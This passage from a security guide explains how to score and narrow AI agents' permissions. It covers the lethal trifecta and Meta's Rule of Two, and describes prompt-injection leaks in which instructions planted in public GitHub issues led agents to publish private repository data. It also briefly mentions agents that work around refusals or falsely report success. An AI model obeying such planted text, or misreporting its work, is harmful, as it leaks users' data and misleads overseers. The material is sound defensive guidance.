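Since nobody has measured the weights, a ranking is only useful if it survives reasonable changes to them. With *r*, *w* and *a* as the weights for reading, writing and administering, the totals are:

- support triage: 3*a* + 7*w*
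- sales report: 3*w* + 4*r*
- coding: 3*w*

The three agents rank in the same order under any sensible set of operation weights. The sales-report agent always scores 4*r* more than the coding agent. The support-triage agent scores 3*a* + 4*w* − 4*r* more than the sales-report agent, which is positive whenever writing and administering are weighted at least as heavily as reading.

| Weights (read, write, administer) | Support triage | Sales report | Coding |
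|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 23 | 10 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 48 | 13 | 9 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 370 | 34 | 30 |

The scale used for the sensitivity ratings can change which agent ranks first. The numbers 1 to 4 put the categories in order, but they don't mean that losing restricted accounts is only a third more harmful than losing customer records. If each step doubled the harm, the ratings would be 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the agents would stay in the same order, with totals of 60, 20 and 12. But if each step multiplied the harm by ten, the sales-report agent would rank first with 1,300, ahead of the support-triage agent with 1,260. This is because the sales-report agent can read the restricted accounts, although that access adds only 4 points on the original scale.

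The two agents swap places in the ranking when each step multiplies the harm by about 9.6. The data owners can then decide whether a leak of the company's accounts would be nearly ten times as bad as a leak of its customer records. If they think it might be, they should treat both agents as urgent.

The order of the other two is also fragile. If the code's owner rated it 4 instead of 3, the coding agent would score 12, still just behind the sales-report agent's 13. If the write weight were also 5, the coding agent would lead by 20 to 19. Scores of 13 and 9 are therefore best treated as a tie.

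### Published scoring schemes

Several organizations have published scoring schemes, so security teams don't have to invent their own. The schemes all refer to risk or blast radius, but their scores measure different things.

Clinton's guide for Anthropic is the simplest. Clinton asks what untrusted content an agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, what its blast radius is, and how well its operators can observe it. He suggests a quick estimate of blast radius as scope times severity. Scope runs from one file to the whole organization, and severity from an anomaly through an annoyance and a data exposure to a true incident. He gives no numbers for either, so the formula is a reminder to consider both. The guide's main strength is that it assesses possible damage separately from exposure to attack and from monitoring.

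But its advice on untrusted content is too lenient because it leaves out ordinary mistakes. Clinton writes that if an agent takes in nothing an outsider could have written, the risk specific to agents is close to zero and the team should move quickly. His own incident-response agent met this condition, since it read only internal logs and messages, but it still did something nobody had planned for.

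The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) comes from an industry body that publishes security guidance, and multiplies four ratings:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without human approval. Permissions cover what it can read, write, execute or delegate, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one bad event. The text describes a five-point scale, but the scoring table has only three points (low, medium and high). Scores on the three-point scale range from 1 to 81.

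The framework's main example is an agent that can change access policies in production, rated 3, 2, 3 and 3. The published score is 48, but the product is 54, and no four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The mistake doesn't affect the method, but a team copying the example should know about it. The method also involves some double counting, because assessors have to rate impact in light of the permissions and autonomy they have granted, then multiply it by the ratings for permissions and autonomy.

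OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, starts from individual weaknesses in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version to 19 March 2026. An assessor first rates a weakness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. The rest of the calculation moves that rating towards 10 according to what the agent is like:

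1. Rate the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors, and add up the ratings. The factors include autonomy, the breadth of its tools, memory between sessions and the ability to modify itself.
2. Subtract the CVSS rating from 10 to get the remaining gap.
3. Multiply the gap by the sum of the factors divided by 10, and then by a threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical.
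4. Add the result to the CVSS rating.
5. Multiply by a mitigation factor of 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS rating is 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum of 10. The factors add up to 6.5, so the increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score is 7.1, which is rated high. OWASP concludes that restricting this agent would help more than fixing the original flaw.

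AIVSS is poorly suited to measuring whether someone has reduced an agent's access. Breadth of tools is only one of ten factors, so changing it barely affects the score of a weakness that is already rated high. In another of OWASP's examples, an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session has a CVSS rating of 8.7 and a final score of 9.7. If its owner replaced its powerful tools with read-only ones and the other ratings stayed the same, the score would fall to 9.6. A careful assessor would also lower the CVSS rating, because read-only tools can do less damage, and that change would account for most of the improvement. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale, with OWASP's ten examples falling between 7.1 and 10.0 and seven of them rated critical.

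Keeper Security, which sells software for managing privileged access, offers a free online calculator called *What's your AI agent blast radius?* It uses ten questions to produce a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more exposure. The score combines attack surface, credential risk, governance and the time needed to detect a compromised agent. The questions cover a company's agents in general, so the score can't rank one workflow against another. The calculator's description doesn't include the weights.

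| Scheme | Inputs | Arithmetic | Testing against incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Scope and severity, with untrusted content, actions and monitoring considered separately | Scope × severity, with no set numbers | None; one account of use at Anthropic |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Criticality, autonomy, permissions, impact | Product of four ratings from 1 to 3 | None reported |
| OWASP | CVSS rating, ten agent factors, threat level, safeguards | Moves the CVSS rating towards 10, then multiplies by 0.67 to 1 | None yet; OWASP plans to calibrate it |
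| Keeper Security | Attack surface, credentials, governance, detection | Weighted total out of 100, with undisclosed weights | None reported |

None of these schemes is backed by evidence that higher scores correspond to greater damage in real incidents. OWASP is the most open about this, describing its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on. It intends to adjust the value when organizations report how well their safeguards work.

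Academic proposals haven't filled the gap. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard list of an agent's components and risks, checks whether its score agrees in direction with another scoring method, but both could be wrong. *Recursive Governance* tests its framework in a simulation and acknowledges that real use would require calibration on operational data. The main proof in *Bounded Agents* requires consistent scores, but they need not be accurate.

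A blast-radius score is harder to test than a forecast because it measures the damage an agent could do. Most incidents stop well short of the worst case, so a small loss from a high-scoring agent doesn't prove the score wrong. A more practical test would use past incidents in which investigators established the agent's permissions. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome would list the systems within the agent's reach, and researchers would then check whether the damage stayed within that list. This would test the reach measure but reveal little about the weights.

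### How a score can mislead

Ratings such as low, medium and high give an order but no distances, so multiplying the numbers assigned to them can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers were chosen. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's method, a system with the highest ratings for permissions and impact and the lowest for criticality and autonomy scores 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, while a system rated medium throughout scores 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If "high" were worth 5 instead of 3, the first system would score 25 and rank above the second. The three-workflow score has the same weakness in its sensitivity ratings. The Cloud Security Alliance sensibly advises assessors to keep the separate ratings as well as the total, since two systems with the same total can be dangerous for different reasons.

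Averaging, by contrast, can hide one severe permission among several mild ones. The support-triage agent's four lines average 12 points. If its owner also let it read a public help site, the new line would add 1 × 1 × 1, or 1 point, and the average would drop to 9.8, a better score even though the agent would have more access. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores across findings.

A sum never falls when an agent gains access, but it can hide a severe permission. Five ticket queues at 6 points each total 30, more than the 27 for administering the whole customer database. The highest single line is therefore worth reporting beside the total. For the three workflows, the highest lines are 27, 9 and 9.

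Some teams count connectors because the number is easy to get, but a count ignores how much each connector scores. The support-triage agent has four connectors, the sales-report agent two and the coding agent one, so the count ranks them in the same order as the score. But the support-triage agent's database connector alone scores more than twice as much as everything the sales-report agent can reach. An owner who removed the support-triage agent's other three connectors could report a 75% reduction, though more than half of the original score would remain.

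A score is also wrong if it covers only declared access. Suppose the machine running the coding agent also holds an administrator key to the customer database. That adds a line worth 27 and brings the agent's total to 36, well above the sales-report agent's, but a reviewer working from the agent's settings page would still record 9. Instructions don't lower the true score either, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. A reviewer should also count permissions that the current model has never used. Clinton drew this lesson from the incident-response agent, and advises limiting access and actions without relying on beliefs about what today's model can't do.

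The hardest error to notice is mixing likelihood into a damage score. In AIVSS, a team that demonstrates strong safeguards multiplies its score by 0.67. Since the score before that step can't exceed 10, the result can't exceed 6.7, which OWASP classes as medium. A team can take an agent from critical to medium without removing any of its permissions. OWASP requires evidence that the safeguards work reliably, but safeguards in front of the agent don't stop a thief who has copied its token, so the possible damage is the same. Keeper Security's calculator has a similar problem, because faster detection lowers the score even if the agents' access stays the same.

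A score that combines likelihood and damage can still be useful for deciding whether to run an agent at all, since that decision depends on both. But it is a poor way to check whether anyone has narrowed the agent's access.

### Turning scores into a work queue

An owner removes permissions one at a time, so the queue should have an entry for each line of the score. The three workflows have seven lines totaling 70 points, 27 of them from the support-triage agent's database access. The reviewer starts with the order given by the score, then adjusts it using the irreversibility mark, the list of what each job needs and the effort each change would take.

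| Access, in order of work | Score | Harm that nobody could undo | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support triage: send mail | 6 | Messages already sent | Remove it, because the job doesn't need it |
| Support triage: administer customer database | 27 | Leaked records; lost records if the agent can also reach the backups | Agree on a smaller role with the database team |
| Support triage: write to shared drive | 9 | Leaked documents | Find out who else relies on the same permission |
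| Sales report: read finance warehouse | 4 | Leaked accounts | Ask which tables the report uses |
| Sales report: write to customer database | 9 | Leaked records | Ask why a report would need to change records |
| Coding: write to 50 repositories | 9 | Leaked code | List the repositories the agent works on |
| Support triage: write to ticket queue | 6 | None, unless a label triggers something like a refund | Check for automatic rules |

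The mailbox permission comes first despite its low score because removing it takes a few minutes and no part of the job depends on it. The database follows, though that change may take weeks if other teams have to design and test a new role. The finance warehouse has the lowest score, but it moves up because a leak would be permanent and it ranked first under the tenfold sensitivity scale. The warehouse's owner can deal with the sales-report agent's other line in the same conversation.

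Likelihood belongs in its own column at this stage, where it can break ties. Three lines score 9, and the support-triage agent's drive access ranks first among them because that agent reads messages from strangers all day. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* suggests starting with agents that combine sensitive data, broad permissions, exposure to outsiders, long-lived credentials and unclear ownership. The article offers this as practical advice without testing it, but most of these factors are easy to check from the inventory.

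An agent with no clear owner may need attention first, whatever its score. The same article describes a finance agent that reconciled invoices and could read suppliers' bank details. Its access stayed active after the employee who set it up left the company. Every request it made looked valid, but no remaining employee could explain why it needed the data. The first step with an agent like this is to find it a new owner or switch it off.

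For the remaining entries, it usually makes sense to remove write access before restricting what the agent can read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's account of running agents internally for a year. The company found that agents worked from incomplete information when permissions were too narrow, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Making ordinary access read-only prevents much of that damage without withholding information the agent needs. It doesn't prevent leaks, so entries such as the finance warehouse still need a limit on what the agent can read.

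Each entry then needs a person responsible, a date and a test that shows the work is complete, such as checking that the system refuses an attempt to use the old permission. Some entries will end with a decision to keep the access because the job requires it. Clinton argues that only people with the authority to accept a risk should do so, and the queue should record who accepted it and when. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends rescoring a system when a contract comes up for renewal and after any material change. A new model should count as a material change, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

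## Permissions that are dangerous together

The coding agent scores only 9 points, the lowest of the three example workflows, but it could be one of the easiest to exploit for leaking data. Suppose at least one of its 50 repositories is public and the others are private. Anyone can then post a bug report for the agent to read, and the agent can open private code and post publicly. These permissions are each ordinary for a coding tool, but together they let a stranger ask for private code and collect it. A reviewer also needs a test for combinations, because adding up the separate lines of the score doesn't reveal this risk.

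### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test comes from the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

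Removing any one of these permissions prevents the theft. An agent that reads and answers strangers' emails but can't open anything confidential has nothing to leak. If it reads only text written by trusted colleagues, an outsider can't give it instructions. If it can't send data outside, the attacker can't collect it.

Owners most often overlook the outward channel, because it may not look like one. A web address can contain data, so an agent that only loads pages or images can still send information to whoever runs the site. Willison even counts a link that the agent shows its user, since clicking it sends the data. A single connector can supply all three properties. A mailbox connector, for example, brings in strangers' messages, opens private ones and sends new ones.

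Willison has collected dozens of examples of such leaks in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. That is good evidence that removing one property works, but those vendors controlled the whole product. A user who combines MCP connectors from several suppliers may create the trifecta from parts that were each acceptable alone. No single supplier can notice this, so the check has to cover the whole workflow.

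### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a broader version of the test. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, and the agent can't restart with an empty memory partway through, Meta requires a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check on them.

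Meta's test differs from Willison's mainly by including "change state". Consider an agent that reads incoming tickets and can delete customer records, but can't send anything outside the company. It passes Willison's test because no data can leave. It fails Meta's because a stranger's ticket could lead it to delete the records. Meta's test therefore covers sabotage and fraud as well as the theft that Willison's covers. However, almost any agent that does more than answer questions has property C, so Meta's test requires supervision for many more workflows.

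Meta's test also depends on what counts as a sensitive system. Suppose an agent has no access to private data, but it reads public comments and posts on the company's social media account. If the reviewer doesn't consider the account sensitive, the agent passes, even though a stranger might get it to post something defamatory. It is safer to treat a system as sensitive if its misuse would matter, even when everything in it is public.

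Passing either test does little to rule out other kinds of damage. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of Meta's rule that labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". But in its own text, Meta excludes agent mistakes and excessive privileges from the rule's scope and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. An agent with only B and C can still wipe a database by accident or have its token stolen.

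### Testing the three workflows

The table uses each agent's access at the start. It assumes that the sales-report agent reads no text from outsiders and that its reports stay inside the company.

| Workflow | Outside text | Private data | Sends data out | Changes data | Willison's test | Meta's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support triage | Customers' tickets | Customer records | Email | Yes | Fails | Fails |
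| Sales report | None | Customer records and company accounts | No | Yes | Passes | Passes, with B and C |
| Coding | Issues on a public repository | Private code | Public repository | Yes | Fails | Fails |

The coding agent should therefore move ahead of the sales-report agent, even though it scores 9 and the sales-report agent scores 13. Its line in the work queue rises from sixth place to fourth, just ahead of the sales-report agent's two lines. The support-triage agent stays first because it has the highest score and all three properties.

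A flag next to the score is a better way to record the result than extra points, because any number of points would be arbitrary and neither test measures quantity. An agent that can read one private file fails the same way as one that can read a million. The flag shows which agents an outsider could use, and the score helps rank the flagged agents.

The sales-report agent's pass depends heavily on the assumption that it reads no outside text. Customer databases often have a notes field, and staff often paste customers' emails into it. If the agent reads that field, it has all three of Meta's properties. The owner can check by listing which fields the agent reads and who can write to them.

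Removing the support-triage agent's permission to send mail is a good start, but the agent may still have other ways to send data out. Some ticket systems email a customer whenever someone adds a comment, and an agent with write access to a shared drive may be able to create a public link. Even with only the access its job needs, the agent would still read strangers' tickets, see customer records and write labels. It would then pass Willison's test but fail a strict reading of Meta's, because writing a label changes state. Wrong labels are easy to correct, so limiting the agent to a fixed list of labels that trigger nothing else seems a reasonable alternative to having a person approve each one.

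### Two leaks from private repositories

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, demonstrates the combination with GitHub's official MCP server and a test account that had a public repository and several private ones. The researchers planted instructions in the public repository's open issues. When the user asked an agent to look at those issues, the agent copied private information into a public pull request (a proposed code change). The information included details of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

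The server's code had no bug. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private information because the server operated through the user's account. The user's request required only the public repository, and a token limited to that repository would have stopped the leak because GitHub would have refused access to the private ones. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but it considers ordinary tokens too rigid and suggests its own product, which can restrict an agent to one repository per session.

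A year later, in July 2026, *GitLost* described a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an AI agent in response to events in a repository. Its author, Levi, works for Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. The workflow he tested could read issues that anyone could post, read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and comment in public. It published the contents of a private repository's README, the file that describes a project. GitHub's safeguards failed to prevent this.

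The default settings would not have allowed the leak. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, a workflow can read its own repository and public ones, but needs an additional token to read other private ones. Whoever creates that token can give it access to specific repositories or to all of them, and leaving out the private repository would have stopped the leak. GitHub also has a setting that restricts the agent's reading tools to the current repository or to public ones. Without it, the tools can read everything the token covers. The setting applies only to those tools, so the owner should also check which repositories the workflow copies into its workspace.

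The tested workflow needed very little write access. GitHub gives these workflows read-only permissions by default and handles writing separately, partly to limit the blast radius. That prevents an agent from damaging private code, but one public comment is enough to leak it. The scoring formula gives 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 points for reading all of an organization's private code and at most 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 for commenting on public material, so the workflow would score no more than 6, less than the coding agent.

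The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix, which is a fair description of prompt injection, but the owner of this workflow could have prevented this leak by changing its token. Both demonstrations used repositories that the researchers set up, so they show that such leaks are possible but not how often they happen. The permissions involved are common, though. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents that help build and test code, describes all three of Willison's properties as part of how these agents normally work.

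### Combinations spread across agents

Two agents can together have the dangerous properties even if one of them passes the test alone. The support-triage agent reads strangers' tickets and can write to the customer database. The sales-report agent reads that database and the company's accounts. A stranger's ticket could therefore influence what the sales-report agent reads, even though nobody outside the company can write to that agent directly. The sales-report agent can also write to the database, so it could pass the accounts to the support-triage agent, which can send email.

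Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a formal method for finding such links. It has five steps:

1. Draw the organization as a tree, with the company at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1 and any smaller units below them. Systems and files are the leaves.
2. Measure the distance between two different resources. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, the distance is 2^−(2D+1). This gives 1/2 for resources in different divisions and 1/8 for resources that share only a division. The distance from a resource to itself is 0.
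3. Multiply the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. The factor depends on labels for confidentiality, integrity and control over access, which a resource also inherits from the units above it. If the two resources have different factors, use the larger.
4. Look for links between agents. One agent has a link to another if it can write to something the other reads. Agents that can message each other directly have a link in both directions, because a reply can also contain instructions.
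5. Calculate the influence potential of each link. For a link through a shared resource, this is the largest result from step 3 between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If it reaches a threshold chosen by the organization, the link goes on a map for review.

For the two agents here, suppose the customer database, ticket queue, shared drive and mailbox belong to a customer operations division, and the finance warehouse belongs to a finance division. Give the customer database and the warehouse a factor of 1.75, which Parisel uses for resources where confidentiality matters, and the others no more than that. The support-triage agent can write to customer operations systems, and the sales-report agent can read the warehouse. The smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so D is 0:

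support triage → sales report = 1.75 × 2^−1 = 0.875

In the other direction, the sales-report agent writes to the customer database, and the support-triage agent reads other systems in the same division, so D is 1:

sales report → support triage = 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875

Parisel's example uses a threshold of 0.21875. The first link is well above it, and the second is exactly equal to it. The paper's discussion of the threshold requires a potential above it, but the formal definition also includes a potential equal to it. This inconsistency affects three of the four links in the example, which are exactly at the threshold. An organization using the method should follow the formal definition because it is more cautious.

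The calculation also shows the effect of a narrower grant. The support-triage agent needs to read some customer records but not change any. If its owner removed its write access to the database, it could no longer write to anything the sales-report agent reads, and the first link would disappear. The second link would remain until the sales-report agent also lost its write access.

However, the formula counts what the first agent can write but not what it can read. The second link's potential is therefore only a quarter of the first's, even though the second link is the one that could carry the company's accounts towards the mailbox. Parisel partly makes up for this with a separate limit on how far apart the resources may be that one agent can reach, directly or through other agents.

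The position of a resource in the tree also affects the result more than its sensitivity does. Sensitivity can at most double a result, while moving one level up the tree quadruples it. Two harmless documents in different divisions therefore get 0.5, while the most sensitive pair of systems within one division gets only 0.25. Since a resource is at distance 0 from itself, the formula also doesn't distinguish reading a database from deleting it. These limitations make the method more useful for finding links than for estimating damage.

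Parisel's check on approvals covers a danger that neither Willison's test nor Meta's addresses directly. If one agent can approve another's access, and the requesting agent can write the evidence the approver reads, the requesting agent may be able to get its own request approved. In Parisel's example, each agent stays within its individual limits, but the pair fails the check.

A path on the map shows only that influence is possible. It doesn't prove that data flowed along it or that one agent could control another, and the model leaves out timing, conditional approvals and message filtering. Parisel proposes the model formally, illustrates it with an invented example, and leaves testing its accuracy to future work. A reviewer can still use the simplest part without arithmetic, by listing what each agent writes and checking which other agents read it.

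### Breaking up a combination

The most direct remedy is to remove one property, and each choice blocks some legitimate work.

An owner can remove outside text by filtering it by author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that hides content below a chosen level of trust. At the strictest level, the agent sees only material that maintainers have merged into the project. Lower levels add content from employees, then from past contributors. The coding agent could still work on bugs that colleagues report, but it would miss a new user's report unless a maintainer approved it first. Filtering out strangers would not work for the support-triage agent, whose job is to handle their messages.

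The filter also treats everything in a private repository as approved, so it would approve a stranger's email that an employee had pasted there. GitHub Next acknowledges that the system can't prevent leaks between repositories, because it tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block it.

Removing the agents' access to private data would have stopped both GitHub leaks, but some work spans repositories. GitHub's documentation describes checking a code change against shared libraries kept elsewhere, and GitHub (2026) describes a team whose agent drafts documentation when changes are merged into the product's code. Limiting the agent to one repository would block both tasks. A token for the two or three repositories involved would allow them, though any private code in those repositories would still be exposed if the agent could also read strangers' text and publish.

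The owner can instead remove the agent's ability to send or change anything without approval. The agent prepares a draft and a person publishes it. This suits a few important actions a day, but it prevents unattended overnight work and delays every reply. It also fails if people stop reading what they approve. Invariant Labs notes that the application in its demonstration prompted users to confirm each action by default, but many users choose to allow everything.

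Some workflows can have all three properties at different times. In Meta's example, an agent researches on the open web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. By Meta's definition, it should also lose its ability to change anything. The agent can then use public information in an internal analysis, but it can't publish the result or go back to the web for a missing detail.

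Splitting the workflow between two agents preserves more of the work. In the coding example, one agent could read public bug reports without access to private code, and the other could work on private code without reading the reports. If the first agent sends the second a free-text summary, however, the summary may contain a stranger's instructions. The owner can prevent this by letting the first agent send only output that ordinary software can check, such as an issue number, a component name from a fixed list and a severity from 1 to 4.

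Checked output loses details that bug reports often depend on. A developer may need the exact error message or the steps that caused the crash, and neither fits a fixed list. A person would have to read those reports and write instructions for the second agent. The split therefore works well for sorting and routing, but less well for fixing unusual bugs. The two parts would still be linked on Parisel's map, because the model doesn't account for filtering. The owner can record this as an approved link and list the exact fields that may cross it.

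## Replacing full-access grants with narrow ones

Most entries in the work queue involve replacing an agent's broad credential with a narrower one without stopping its work. It is safer to set up the narrow access beside the old, test it on real tasks and only then remove the old credential. Trimming the live credential looks quicker, but the first sign of a mistake is then a failed task, and people usually respond by restoring full access in a hurry.

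### The removal procedure

1. Write down every operation the job needs. Oso's *How to Prevent Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) suggests naming the task, the resource, the action and any limits on the values. "Access to Jira", a ticket system, then becomes "create tickets in project ABC, filling in only the summary, description and severity". The support-triage agent needs four operations: read open tickets, set their labels and routing, read the records of customers with open tickets, and read the help articles.
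2. Create a separate identity for the agent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, technology chief of the company KloudStax, bases the details on who the work is for. An agent that does a job for the business, such as ticket triage, runs as itself. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do.
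3. Give the new identity the narrow grant, and leave the old grant alone for now.
4. Replay normal and rare tasks with the new credential only, using a test copy for anything that writes. The rare tasks should include awkward cases. If a customer replies to a closed ticket, for example, the support-triage agent may not find the customer's record until the ticket reopens.
5. Switch the live workflow to the new credential, starting with a small share of the work if possible. Watch the old credential for a few days. If something still uses it, another program shares it and needs its own replacement.
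6. Revoke the old credential, including any refresh token, and remove the consent or role behind it. The support-triage agent was a database administrator, so its owner also has to look for accounts that it created.
7. Confirm that the old credential no longer works, by sending the same harmless request before and after the revocation. If the request already failed beforehand, a refusal afterwards shows nothing.

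The replay is trustworthy because it uses a separate identity. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, an app can hold one permission from Entra, the company's identity system, and another from Exchange itself. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains that the app gets the combined access of both. If an administrator grants an app access to one mailbox but leaves its old grant for all mailboxes in place, the app can still read every mailbox. A replay under the app's existing identity would therefore succeed even if the new grant were too narrow, because the old grant would supply the missing access. Microsoft's test command doesn't catch the mistake, since it ignores permissions from Entra.

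Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* recommends a similar separation, in which developers set up a second project with only the narrow scopes and test the app there. After moving the app to those scopes, they revoke the old tokens and ask users to consent again. Google suggests doing both while people are using the app, because revoking a token earlier makes background work fail. An agent that runs overnight has no user present to consent, so its new credential has to work before developers revoke the old one.

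An agent's final answer is poor evidence that a replay succeeded, because the agent may have worked around a refusal or reported success despite one. The tester should look for refusals in the target system's log and decide whether each one occurred because the list of operations was incomplete or because the agent was doing something outside its job. Several runs of each task are better than one, because an agent can make different calls each time.

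Revocation also may not take effect immediately. Exchange Online caches an app's permissions for 30 minutes to 2 hours, depending on how recently the app used them. Microsoft's test command bypasses this cache, so it can show the new permissions while real requests still succeed under the old ones. Some other services check access tokens without contacting the system that issued them, so a copied token keeps working after revocation until it expires. The final check should use a real request, repeated after the longest delay the service allows.

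### Rolling back without restoring full access

A task that nobody thought to replay may fail after the switch. Suppose the support-triage agent can't find customers whose accounts have merged, because the ticket has the old account number and the database has the new one. The owner can have a person route those tickets for a day and then add merged accounts to the agent's access, without making it a database administrator again.

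Some failures need fixing sooner. An administrator can then give the new identity a broader role that the system removes automatically after a few hours. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an automatic expiry becomes permanent in practice. Reactivating the old token would be worse, since anyone who had copied it would regain access too. It is best to agree in advance who may approve the broader role and for how long, since people under pressure to fix an outage tend to ask for full access.

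Oso recommends first reducing an agent to read-only access when the cause of a problem is unclear. The agent can still summarize and draft while someone investigates, but it can also leak whatever it reads. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent's identity and undoing its changes, as they would test any other feature.

### Files and mail

Google Drive's broad scope, "drive", lets an app do almost anything the user can, including deleting files and changing who can see them. Google recommends "drive.file" for most apps. It covers only files the user opens or creates with the app, and a file picker lets the user choose which files to open. The app can still change those files. The read-only scope, "drive.readonly", prevents changes but covers every file the account can open.

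The support-triage agent's owner can give it read-only access to one folder by combining a scope with a separate account, since no scope alone is that narrow. The owner creates an account for the agent, shares the help-article folder with it as a viewer, and grants "drive.readonly". The token can then read everything the account can open, which is only that folder and whatever colleagues have shared with the whole company.

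Connectors often request broad access by default. Google tells people who connect agents through its own Drive server to add both "drive.readonly" and "drive.file", so an agent that uses a person's account can read all of that person's files. Workato's *Google Drive MCP server* lists full Drive access as a default that the connector requests in addition to the scopes an administrator selects, so selecting narrower scopes doesn't remove it. According to Google, agents built inside Google Workspace can also request all Google data by default, although an administrator can limit each agent to specified scopes. The consent screen shows what a connector will receive more reliably than the options someone selected.

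Gmail has one scope that only sends messages and another that only reads them, but neither covers an agent that drafts replies. Google's example settings for connecting an agent to Gmail (Google) request "gmail.readonly" and "gmail.compose". The second scope allows sending as well as drafting, so even if the owner expects a person to check every draft, the agent's token can send a message without that check. Together, the two scopes also give an agent all three of Willison's properties.

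Microsoft handles files differently. An ordinary permission such as "Files.Read.All" takes effect as soon as an administrator approves it, whereas SharePoint's "Selected" permissions give no access at first. Microsoft describes three conditions for access:

- an administrator approves the Selected permission for the app
- someone gives the app a role, such as read or write, on a particular site, list, folder or file
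- the app's token includes the permission.

An administrator can later remove one of these roles or withdraw the approval, which blocks access to every resource that depended on it. However, SharePoint accepts any permission in the token, so a leftover "Files.Read.All" still allows access to files outside the selected sites.

Access to a single site may still be too broad because, according to michev.info, it covers every item in the site and its child sites. *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that access to a folder covers all the files inside. This suits an agent that needs one set of documents. A folder grant adds maintenance, though, because the folder stops inheriting the site's permissions. An administrator who later tightens the site's permissions has to update the folder's separately.

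For mail, an administrator can assign an app a role over a chosen group of mailboxes. The role also limits what the app can do in them. One role lets an app read messages without their bodies or attachments, and another lets it change and delete messages but not send them. However, an app that may read a mailbox can read all the messages in it. Some older set-ups limit access to mailboxes through application access policies, which Microsoft now calls a legacy feature and advises against for new configurations.

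### Code, customer records and chat

A fine-grained GitHub token covers only the repositories its owner selects and has separate settings for issues, code, pull requests and other kinds of data, unlike GitHub's older personal tokens with the "repo" scope. A fine-grained token still belongs to a person, so it suits a developer's own assistant better than a shared agent.

A GitHub App gives a shared agent its own identity. An administrator installs the app on chosen repositories, and the app requests installation tokens, which last an hour and can cover fewer repositories than the installation does. The private key the app uses to request them doesn't expire. Anyone who holds the key can get a new token for any repository where the app is installed, so it belongs in a separate service, where the agent can't read it.

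Neither kind of token can confine an agent to one branch or folder, so an agent with write access to code can overwrite any branch without a protection rule. Thakker would let a coding agent commit to its own branch and propose changes, but not merge them or push to protected branches. He wants the version-control system to enforce these limits so that they hold even if the agent gets around its own command policy.

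Salesforce's scopes do little to narrow an agent's access. The common "api" scope lets an app use the programming interface with whatever access the logged-in user has, so an agent logged in as an administrator gets an administrator's access. The owner should create a dedicated integration user with almost no permissions, then add access to only the record types and fields the job needs. Sharing rules control which records of each type the user can see, but the "View All Data" and "Modify All Data" permissions override them. Custom code inside Salesforce can also run with more access than the user who calls it.

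In Slack, the main choice is between a user token, which acts as a person, and a bot token, which acts as the app. A bot with permission to read public channels can read only those that someone has added it to. But colleagues can add it to more channels without an administrator, and once it joins a channel, it can usually read the older messages too. Slack doesn't let an administrator remove scopes from an existing token, so getting a narrower one requires revoking the old token and reinstalling the app.

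### Cloud roles and databases

Access Analyzer, a tool in Amazon's cloud service AWS, can draft a policy for an agent's role by listing the actions it finds in up to 90 days of CloudTrail logs. The draft saves typing, but like any list based on past use, it can miss infrequent work such as year-end tasks. It also doesn't identify individual reads of stored files, and it leaves blanks where somebody has to name the files or databases the agent may use. If the owner fills every blank with a wildcard, the listed actions apply to everything in the account.

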